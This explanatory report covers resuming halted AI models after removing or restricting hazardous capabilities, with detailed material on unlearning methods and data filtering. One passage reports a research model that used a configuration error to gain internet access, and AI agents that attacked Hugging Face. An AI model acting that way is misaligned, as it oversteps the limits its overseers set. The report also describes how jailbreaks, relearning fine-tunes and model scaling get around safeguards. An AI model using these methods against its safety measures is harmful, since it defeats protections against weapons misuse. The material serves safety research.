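# Resuming general AI models with hazardous capabilities removed or restricted

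## What it means to resume a model without its dangerous capabilities

A general AI model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing software and explaining medical papers. The same model may also be able to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. The ability to give serious help with such attacks is a *hazardous capability*. Several proposals for governing AI would halt work on a model once tests find a hazardous capability. One possible way to end the halt is partial resumption, in which the developer may continue work on the model only after removing the capability or limiting who can use the model and for what. How well this works depends on how thorough the available techniques are and how easily someone else can undo them.

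### How a halt begins and ends

A general moratorium stops everyone from a given date. A threshold-triggered halt stops a developer when a particular model fails a particular set of tests. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out a scheme of this kind at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It has five steps:

1. Evaluate. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models, meaning those near or beyond the limit of current ability, for dangerous capabilities.
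2. Pause. When a model fails, its developer stops all further training of it and does not deploy it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any that are already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Notify. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work.
4. Analyse. The developer isolates the model, tries to find out why it failed, and puts safety measures in place.
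5. Resume. Work restarts only if the model reaches a safety threshold.

The last step contains the *resumption condition*, which is what a developer must show before it may train a halted model further or deploy it again. Alaga and Schuett leave this condition mostly open. They see the thresholds for pausing and resuming as closely related, but think the bar for resuming might be higher, so that a halted model would face harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. They propose no values for either threshold. They expect the decision to be made case by case, at the discretion of the developer itself, the developers voting together (which may raise antitrust problems), an auditor or a regulator.

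The scheme also stops all training of a model that failed, yet its remedies include further training to make the model safer. If developers are to remove a capability during a halt, the halt needs an exemption for remedial training, and presumably someone to check that developers use the exemption only for that purpose.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a worldwide halt to the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The proposal excludes narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. A model could be deployed only if it had no dangerous capabilities. Independent testers would attack the model to look for these, and the list of what counts as dangerous could change as AI improves. Training has a stricter condition, which is that someone can guarantee the system's safety. A developer who removes a model's weapons knowledge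 would therefore meet, at best, only the deployment condition.

### Where a model's knowledge sits

In *pretraining*, the longest and most expensive stage of making a language model, a program gives the model an enormous amount of text and has it predict each next fragment. After every batch of predictions, the program adjusts the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it up, to make better predictions more likely. If the text includes virology papers, the model learns some virology because that helps it predict them. Nobody enters the facts one by one, and a fact ordinarily isn't stored in its own separate set of weights.

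*Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. It takes far less data and computing than pretraining, and anyone with the model's weights can do it for any purpose.

A developer can try to remove a dangerous capability at different stages. *Data filtering* removes hazardous material from the training data, which requires pretraining a new model. *Unlearning* trains a finished model further so that it no longer shows selected knowledge. Other methods concentrate hazardous knowledge during training in parts of the model that the developer can later detach.

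Outside access to the weights depends on how the developer releases the model. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, and people send requests through an app or a programming interface. With *open weights*, the developer publishes them for anyone to download and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, points out that nobody can recall a model after that. Users can also get around its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it or by *jailbreaking* it, which means wording requests so that the safeguards don't block them. Alaga and Schuett want developers in their scheme to keep frontier weights closed because a pause that includes cutting off access would not affect copies on other people's computers.

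### Removal and restriction

Suppose neither of two models will reveal a building's door code. The untaught model was trained on text that never contained the code. The filtered model was pretrained on text that included the code and could recite it, but a filter blocks any answer containing the code before it reaches the user. The two models look the same to a user who types ordinary questions.

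Someone who switches off the filter, or finds a wording that it misses, can get the code from the filtered model. No wording will get it out of the untaught model, but people can supply the code in a prompt or by fine-tuning, and then that model has it too. The choice of model also affects honest users such as the caretaker, who has every right to the code. He can get it from the filtered model if the developer lets him past the filter, but he can't get it from the untaught model.

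*Removal* means changing a model so that the capability is absent from its weights. *Restriction* leaves the capability in the weights and controls who can use it, or for what. A common tool of restriction is the *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges hazardous. Training a model to refuse is also restriction, because the knowledge remains in the weights. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* makes the same distinction between safeguards that teach a model to suppress hazardous knowledge and unlearning, which aims to remove it. Removal describes a developer's aim, but the attempt may only hide the capability, and a few direct questions to the model will not show which has happened.

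Claude Fable 5 is a clear example of restriction. Anthropic launched it for the public in June 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic states that the two are the same underlying model. On Fable 5, classifiers send requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model. Mythos 5 runs with some of those safeguards lifted. US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models that month. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier and did not remove anything from the model's weights.

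A developer can also combine removal and restriction. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest serving an unlearned model to ordinary users and the full model to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The developer then has two sets of weights and must still guard the full set, because it retains the hazardous capabilities.

Proposals seem to differ on whether a model could resume with its dangerous capabilities restricted but not removed. Alaga and Schuett seem to allow it, since their safety measures include staged release and limits on users, uses and internet access. PauseAI's demand that no dangerous capabilities be *present* reads more naturally as a demand for removal, because a filtered model still has them. Official US usage leans the same way. The definition of "dual-use foundation model" from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications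 agency, covers models with seriously dangerous capabilities even when the developer adds safeguards to keep users from accessing those capabilities.

### The WMDP test

A developer has to specify which knowledge to remove, and usually does so with two collections of text, a *forget set* that covers the knowledge to remove and a *retain set* that covers the knowledge to keep. Li and colleagues, for example, built a forget set for biology from published research papers and another for cybersecurity from passages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their retain set was general text from Wikipedia. They kept the test questions out of the forget sets because they wanted a method that could remove a whole field of knowledge using only a sample of it.

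Those questions make up WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public test that researchers have since used widely in work on removal. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. (The Center for AI Safety's summary gives 4,157, the count in an earlier release.) Academics and technical consultants mapped out how an attacker might proceed in each field and wrote questions the attacker might encounter. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-4 scored 82% on the biology questions, 65% on chemistry and 55% on cybersecurity.

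One sample question in the paper asks which of four mutations often arises in a certain part of the poliovirus genome when the virus adapts to growing in cell culture. Knowing the answer would do little to help someone make a weapon, but a model that correctly answers this and several hundred similar questions has evidently learned a good deal of specialist virology.

WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge by proxy. A public exam made of dangerous facts would give those facts to anyone who downloaded it, so Li and colleagues collected questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. For example, research on making known pathogens more transmissible leads up to the design of new ones. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and the test can cover those parts separately. The Center for AI Safety colours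 general science green, the dangerous material red and the knowledge between them yellow. WMDP's questions cover the yellow knowledge, in the hope that a method that removes it will also remove the red.

Li and colleagues tested that hope on a small scale. They took 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish and gave them to a model with seven billion weights before and after unlearning. Both times, the model's scores on the withheld questions were close to its scores on the public ones. This is some evidence that scores on the public questions track knowledge of more hazardous material, at least in biology and for one small model.

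WMDP measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which limits what it can prove about a capability. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would want from it. But a model with a high score may still be safe, because it may lack the reasoning to put the pieces of that knowledge in order.

### The case for partial resumption

Most uses of a general model have nothing to do with weapons, and a full halt would stop them all. Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that more than 95% of sessions never triggered the classifiers' switch to the weaker model. This figure is early and comes from the company itself, but it is rough support for the claim that most uses are harmless. Some of the diverted sessions must have been harmless too, since Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block too much. However, a count of sessions doesn't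 measure how much the diverted ones mattered to users, and some beneficial work is closely related to hazardous work. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its protein designers, and Fable 5's biology classifier mostly diverts that sort of work.

A second argument concerns the threshold for pausing. Alaga and Schuett want it set very high because a pause is so intrusive, and they note that one could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars. If a halted model can return in reduced form, a false alarm costs less, and a regulator could call halts earlier. PauseAI would hardly see that as a gain, as it wants the halt to last until people know how to build such systems safely.

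Partial resumption needs four premises:

1. A developer can separate the hazard from the model's general ability.
2. The removal lasts.
3. Someone other than the developer can check it.
4. The hazards that the developer removes are the ones that justified the halt.

Removal assumes that a model can lose what an attacker needs and keep what a doctor or a network administrator needs. If that is false, the resumed model will be worse at harmless work, or it will reconstruct the missing knowledge from what it kept. Scientific knowledge is somewhat harder to separate out than a door code. A code is arbitrary, so a model that never read it cannot work it out, but in science one fact often follows from others. Restriction similarly assumes that a classifier can tell hazardous requests from harmless ones.

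Removed capabilities can be more or less difficult to restore. *Relearning* is the recovery of removed knowledge by fine-tuning. *In-context recovery* happens without changing the weights, when someone supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. *Recovery effort* is the computing, data, skill and time needed to restore the capability, and *tamper resistance* is how well a safeguard survives changes to the model's weights or internal activity. A resumption condition would have to specify how much recovery effort is enough, and against which attackers. For a restricted model, the restriction lasts only as long as the filter works and nobody steals the weights.

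Checking matters because developers have a strong incentive to have their models pass. Alaga and Schuett worry that developers who test their own models will, intentionally or not, do so in ways that keep the models under the threshold. PauseAI warns against relying on evaluations alone. The premise requires a test that an outsider can carry out and that a model would fail if its dangerous knowledge had only been hidden.

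The fourth premise concerns the reasons for the halt. NTIA's definition lists evading human control through deception alongside weapons and hacking, and removing biology or chemistry from a model does not address such evasion. Real halts have had mixed reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, cites early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's critical level of cyber capability, and a separate incident in which OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September OpenAI paused training again after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company had tightened security and barred internet access. Weaker cyber skills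 might have made the research model's escape less likely, but removing knowledge of pathogens or nerve agents would not have affected it.

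## Unlearning: suppressing knowledge in a trained model

Unlearning is the only removal method that works directly on the halted model, so a developer that has already paid for a model will probably try it first. It takes little compute compared with pretraining a new model, because most of the methods below need no more than a few hundred updates to the weights.

Perfect unlearning would produce a model that behaves, under any test or attack, like one that never saw the forget set. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) call this true forgetting. They distinguish it from behavioural suppression, where the model merely stops giving the knowledge in reply to ordinary prompts, and from an intermediate result, where the internal traces of the knowledge weaken but remain. They argue that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence for hazardous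 knowledge, since some attackers will have the weights. They judge that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it.

### How RMU works

In 2024, Li and colleagues published the method RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) together with the WMDP test. Newer methods outperform RMU, but researchers still use it as a baseline, and most later ideas are easier to understand for a reader who knows how it works.

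A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called its *activations*, and the next layer works from that list. RMU scrambles the activations at one layer when the text is hazardous, and tries to leave them alone otherwise. It goes like this:

1. The developer makes two copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other will change.
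2. The developer picks a layer $\ell$ fairly early in the stack and draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, which stays the same throughout.
3. The changing copy reads text from the forget set. The program measures how far its activations at layer $\ell$ are from a point some distance out along $\mathbf{u}$.
4. Both copies read text from the retain set. The program measures how far apart their activations are.
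5. The program adjusts the weights of the changing copy to shrink both distances, then repeats with new text.

The distance in step 3 is the forget loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, $L_f$ is its length in tokens, and $t$ is one of its tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the list of activations that the changing copy produces for that token at layer $\ell$. The target is the unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ multiplied by the number $c$. The double bars with the small 2s mean squared distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over passages.

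The distance in step 4 is the retain loss, in which $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the frozen copy's activations and the other symbols have the same meaning for the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training minimises the two together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

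The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight training gives to preserving harmless behaviour. Li and colleagues used values between 350 and 1,600, depending on the model.

An earlier version of the method steered the activations towards those of a novice in the subject, rather than in a random direction. When Li and colleagues analysed that version, they found that the direction made no difference and that the effect came from making the activations larger. For the two bigger models they set $c$ at 300, which makes activations on hazardous text so large that the later layers apparently can't process them.

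For RMU, Li and colleagues updated the weights in only three layers ($\ell$ and the two before it), and within those layers only the blocks that they believe encode knowledge. This saves memory but leaves every other layer with whatever it had learned about viruses or software exploits.

### What RMU took out, and what went with it

Li and colleagues ran RMU on three open models, all much smaller than today's leading ones. They tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP and general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Two MMLU subjects, virology and computer security, are closely related to the forget set. Scores are percentages, shown before and after unlearning, and guessing would score 25.

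| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The overall MMLU score barely changed, and college biology fell by only one to five points. But Yi-34B dropped to the level of guessing on MMLU's virology questions and lost 38 points on computer security, though both sets of questions are introductory. Such a model would be little use to a medical student studying infections or to a junior network administrator.

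The retain set was part of the trouble. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for it, an obvious way to protect neighbouring subjects. They found that RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because retain texts too similar to the forget set taught the model the unlearned material again. They didn't attempt chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. These results therefore provide no support for a resumption condition that covers chemical weapons.

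Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge in three ways. One was to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the right answer from the model's activations. It did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. Another was an automated search for a string of characters that would jailbreak the model. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but against the unlearned version it produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on one processor. This result is encouraging, although the trial used only two prompts.

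Li and colleagues then fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its score on the WMDP cyber questions recovered. They concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from open models, and acknowledged that because it changes only three layers, it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. The probe's failure is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, because it rules out only one simple way of reading the activations.

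### Three other ways to unlearn

*Gradient-difference* methods work on the model's output instead of its activations. Ordinary training makes the next token of a text more probable. Gradient ascent runs this in reverse on the forget set, so that the model finds those passages less and less probable, and a gradient-difference method adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. If $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a passage $x$, the method minimises

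$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}[\log \pi_\theta(x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{retain}}}[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$$

where $\lambda$ weighs the retain set against the forget set. The weakness is in the left-hand term. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so there is always more to gain by making the forget set still less probable, and the model's general command of language eventually suffers. Li and colleagues tested an early method of this type, LLMU, on Zephyr-7B. It lowered the WMDP biology score by only four points, to 59.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.1% to 44.7% and the model's score for conversation collapsed from 7.33 to 1.00. One might expect reversed training to retrace the original learning backwards, but Shankar and colleagues say that it sends the model down a new path and leaves most of the underlying representations intact.

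*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, deals with the missing lower limit. Developers often train assistants on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. NPO keeps only the second half of the pair and treats the forget set as a collection of dispreferred answers. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

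where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss reacts. The loss approaches zero as the passage becomes improbable, so there is a floor. In effect NPO is gradient ascent with a brake. Each passage's push has a weight of $2\sigma(\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the model's probability for the passage falls. With $\beta = 1$, a passage that has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability gets about 2% of the initial push.

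*Circuit breaking* also works on the model's activations. It is meant to interrupt a model as it starts producing something harmful, as a circuit breaker cuts the current. Like RMU, it keeps activations on harmless text close to the original model's. On hazardous text, it penalises activations that point in a similar direction to the original model's. The loss is zero once the two are at right angles or further apart, so the activations have no fixed target. MLP Breaking, a 2025 method by Sondej and Yang included in the tests below, does the same to the output of the blocks in each layer that hold knowledge.

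### How the knowledge comes back

Several groups have since recovered unlearned knowledge. Xiao and colleagues cite attacks by Łucki and colleagues (2025) and Lynch and colleagues (2024) that used only prompting. These attacks undercut the optimistic reading of Li and colleagues' two-prompt trial. Xiao and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set restored the rest.

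Relearning experiments don't necessarily show that a model retained the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. If a model answers virology questions after someone fine-tunes it on virology papers, it may have just learned virology from the papers, as a model that had truly forgotten the subject would.

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to meet this objection. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the codes of ten doors. An attacker then reteaches it eight of the codes and asks for the other two. Door codes are arbitrary, so knowing eight doesn't help the model work out the rest. If it now gives the two remaining codes, it must have retained them through the unlearning. Reteaching all ten would not show this, because the model could simply have learned them again.

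Deeb and Roger's test splits the forget set into two parts, chosen so that the facts in one reveal as little as possible about the facts in the other. The developer applies unlearning to both parts. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on one part, and the model's score on the other measures how much knowledge survived unlearning. Xiao and colleagues report that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for the leading methods of the time.

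Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on newer methods, giving the attacker 80% of the facts and holding out 20%. One of their forget sets, taken from Deeb and Roger, consists of twentieth-century events and their dates, so knowing some of the facts gives little help in working out the others. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, originally scored 68.4% on this set. RMU lowered the score to 33.0%, but after the attack it was 64.3% on the held-out dates. For NPO the figures were 27.9% and 63.4%.

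RMU and NPO blocked access to the facts but left most of them in the weights. Fine-tuning may well have repaired a general skill, such as answering questions about dates, rather than restoring individual dates. But even then, the model could produce the right dates only if they were still in the weights.

### Why relearning is so quick

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based on the geometry of activations. A model's activations on the forget set vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. The few directions, which the researchers call dominant components, carry what many texts have in common, such as topic and style, while the remaining minor components carry what is particular to each text.

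Unlearning mostly changes the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues saw this with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking alike. Relearning then reverses those same changes, often by more than 90%, while changes to minor components mostly stay. In their theoretical model, the share of the change that relearning undoes along component $k$ is roughly

$$1 - e^{-a\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps, and $a$ is a positive constant. Take a dominant component with a hundred times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has undone 95% of the change to the dominant component, it has undone about 3% of the change to the minor one.

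This would explain why an attacker needs only a sample of the forget set. The sample shares its topic and style with the held-out texts, so fine-tuning on it repairs the dominant components for all of them. The formula assumes that training is a series of small, regular changes, which is only approximately true of real models. The measurements don't depend on the formula, and they showed the same pattern for forget sets of different sizes.

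### Defences from 2026

If relearning reverses changes to dominant components, a developer could try changing other components instead. Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning, does this by subtracting the average activation direction and the strongest few components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Altering the dominant components then does little to reduce the loss. They subtracted 32 of 4,096 directions for the cyber questions and 8 for the biology questions.

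Sondej and Yang added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, both with and without their earlier technique CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which filters the dominant components out of each weight update. They compared their method with SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), a method for finding weights at which the unlearning survives small disturbances. The table gives the scores of Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning and then after Deeb and Roger's attack. The original model scored 57.6% on the cyber questions and 64.0% on biology.

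| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, after attack | Biology, unlearned | Biology, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 66.7 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
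| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

Adding the minor-components method to plain RMU gains about one point. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and the minor-components method adds to it. On the cyber questions, SAM adds more. Even so, the results in the last two rows are unlike any above them. After the attacker trained on four-fifths of the material for 100 passes, the model's score on the remaining fifth stayed within about seven points of guessing. General knowledge hardly declined, with MMLU at 64.5% or higher compared with 65.1% originally.

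In the biology column, gradient ascent and NPO end up above the original model, which recovery alone can't explain. The biology facts may not be as independent of one another as door codes, or fine-tuning may have made the model more confident, which could raise the score because it is the average probability the model gives to the right option. Either way, part of the apparent recovery in biology is probably something else, so the dates are cleaner evidence.

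The test is also tiny, with 203 cyber questions and 144 biology questions, so the held-out fifth contains about 41 and 29. The minor-components method's 3.3-point advantage over CIR in biology amounts to roughly one question. The result depends on tuning too. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted 2 directions in biology instead of 8, the score after the attack was 36.7%, worse than without their method. They did get broadly similar results on two other models, of eight and nine billion weights, and in a comparison where both versions started from nearly the same score.

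They also tried a harsher attack, which pulls the unlearned model's activations back towards those of the original. It erased everything gradient ascent had gained on the cyber questions, while the best combination with minor components rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. The attack is an informative stress test but not a realistic threat, since an attacker who has the original model has no need to repair the unlearned one.

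*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents BECON, an algorithm that tries to make harmful fine-tuning slow, regardless of where the knowledge is stored. Fine-tuning is like walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the model's error on the attacker's data. Earlier work tried to make this landscape very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so that steps short enough not to overshoot in the steep directions make little progress along the flat ones. The *condition number* $\kappa$, the largest curvature divided by the smallest, measures this unevenness. In the standard analysis, the squared distance to the attacker's goal after $t$ steps is at most $(1 - 1/\kappa)^t$ times the squared distance at the start.

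Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the "at most" in the argument gives only the attacker's slowest possible progress, so the attack could go much faster. They derived a limit on how fast it can go, which depends on the slope of the landscape as well as on $\kappa$. BECON therefore also trains the model to sit on a plateau, where one step of harmful fine-tuning reduces the error as little as possible. They report that models treated this way resist relearning better after unlearning and keep most of their general usefulness. Their proofs assume a landscape with a single valley, which language models don't have, so the case for BECON rests on its experiments.

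### Changing the learning rate

Every fine-tuning run has a *learning rate*, which sets how far the weights move at each step. An attacker can try several and keep the one that works best, so a researcher who tests a defence at only one may overestimate how well it works.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defences at a range of learning rates, counting the training steps each model needed to reach 60% on WMDP's biology questions. At the lowest rate, most of the defences appeared to work. With TAR, a method built to resist tampering, the model's score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps. At a rate ten times higher, it passed 60% after about 66 steps. At the best rate for the attacker, RMU and circuit breaking each lasted about 23 steps, NPO about 40 and a gradient-difference method about 50. None of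 the unlearning methods lasted longer than TAR, though a model pretrained on filtered data took about 126 steps.

The 60% target overstates how much knowledge the attacks recovered. The unmodified Llama model scored only 48% at the start, so every attacked model finished above the original's score, and some of that gain must come from new learning or practice with the questions. The step counts do indicate how much extra training the defences force an attacker to do. At the highest rate, the unmodified model needed 10 steps to reach 60% and the RMU model needed about 23, so unlearning added about 13 steps.

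Rosati and colleagues' defence, SpecDef, did better in these runs. It multiplies some of the largest values in the weights, which makes the loss landscape extremely steep in a few directions, and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. Scores on general tests changed by at most about a point, and applying SpecDef to a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds. Whenever the multiplier was large enough, fine-tuning wrecked the model at every learning rate they tried, and optimisers designed to cope with steep landscapes didn't help. SpecDef doesn't remove knowledge itself, and Rosati and colleagues applied it to an unlearned model to keep the knowledge from coming back.

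They then proved that the defence can't stop a well-informed attacker. Someone who understands it can make the model $k$ times as large, which reduces the multiplier to its $k$-th root. If the defender uses a multiplier of a million, tripling the model's size reduces it to 100. The extra computing grows in proportion to the model's size, which is expensive but hardly prohibitive for a well-funded attacker.

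Rosati and colleagues believe the proof covers any defence that works by slowing down harmful training. BECON would seem to be one. Nguyen and colleagues cite the proof and read it as a limit on defences that rely purely on curvature, which fits their case for adding plateaus. Whether a plateau escapes the limit is unsettled. The minor-components method has a better claim to fall outside it, because Xiao and colleagues argue that relearning can't reliably rebuild the minor components at any speed: they differ from text to text, so the attacker's examples pull in different directions and cancel out. Rosati and colleagues tested neither method. Until someone runs both through a wide range of learning rates, with far more than 41 held-out questions, a regulator has little reason to treat either as erasure. (Some researchers instead train a new model to copy a suppressed one, hoping that the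 hidden knowledge stays behind.)

### Training the model again after unlearning

Li and colleagues didn't regard relearning as a problem for closed models. A developer that keeps the weights can apply unlearning as the last step before deployment, and outsiders then can't fine-tune the weights directly. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, it can unlearn again after each customer's job. This is a reasonable defence of unlearning as a condition for *deploying* a halted model, as long as the weights stay secret and the suppression withstands prompting.

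Permission to *train* the model further raises a separate problem, because further training is fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Fan and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning. They also mention that quantisation, a routine way to compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, can revive the targeted knowledge. A developer could therefore pass a test, resume ordinary work in good faith and unintentionally restore the hazardous capability.

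So a test result applies only to one set of weights. After each round of training or compression, the developer would have to test again and perhaps unlearn again, which could further damage the model's knowledge of subjects like virology. Shankar and colleagues count repeated unlearning among the field's unsolved problems.

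## Filtering hazardous material out of the training data

Data filtering can't remove hazardous knowledge from an existing model. Deleting a virology paper from the dataset doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it, so the developer has to start again from random weights and pay for pretraining a second time.

Filtering suits the successor of a halted model better than the halted model itself, because a developer that was going to train a new model anyway pays only for the filter. But the halt that Alaga and Schuett propose also applies to similar models, so the exemption for remedial training would have to cover a full pretraining run. The regulator would have to grant it before there was a finished model to test, but could first ask for results from small filtered models. Researchers have published several experiments of that kind.

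### A blocklist and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models from scratch that differed mainly in how much biology text a filter had removed from their training data. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that builds and publishes open models. Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, in a phase called *annealing*, included many more scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and exercises in following instructions.

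The filter had to find text on the subjects of WMDP's biology questions among about 410 million web documents. It worked like this:

1. The researchers had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They then had it check each term for relevance to biological risk.
2. They dropped terms that are common throughout biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178. The list includes "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", but also "bioinformatics".
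3. A program searched every document and kept those with fewer than two blocklist terms, about 92% of the total.
4. A small text classifier read the remaining documents and estimated the probability that each contained the unwanted knowledge. The program removed any document above a threshold.

The filter kept a flagged document only if the classifier gave it less than about a 1% probability of being harmful. With a threshold of 50% instead, the filter removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents.

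The *strong filter* omits the classifier and discards everything the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. The *weak filter* treats the pretraining documents the same way but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96%. Filtered models were trained on a little of their remaining data more than once to reach the same 550 billion tokens.

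Building and running the filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model, even with the classifier used in both phases. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, while one training run took about five days on 128. The contract for all the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000. A leading developer would pay far more to retrain one of its own models, but the filter would add little to that cost.

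### Scores without outside information

Before testing their models, O'Brien and colleagues examined the WMDP biology questions and found that a test-taker can score 46% by always choosing the longest option. Three other language models all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two harder versions. The robust version leaves out those 405 questions. The *cloze* version gives the model each question without a list of options, measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable one. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

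| Filter | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist throughout (strong) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, with classifier in annealing (weak) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze questions, and their general ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test of text comprehension, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering makes models smarter. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their separate measure of harmless biology because both overlap with WMDP, so the filtered models might do well on that measure and still be useless to a student of infectious diseases.

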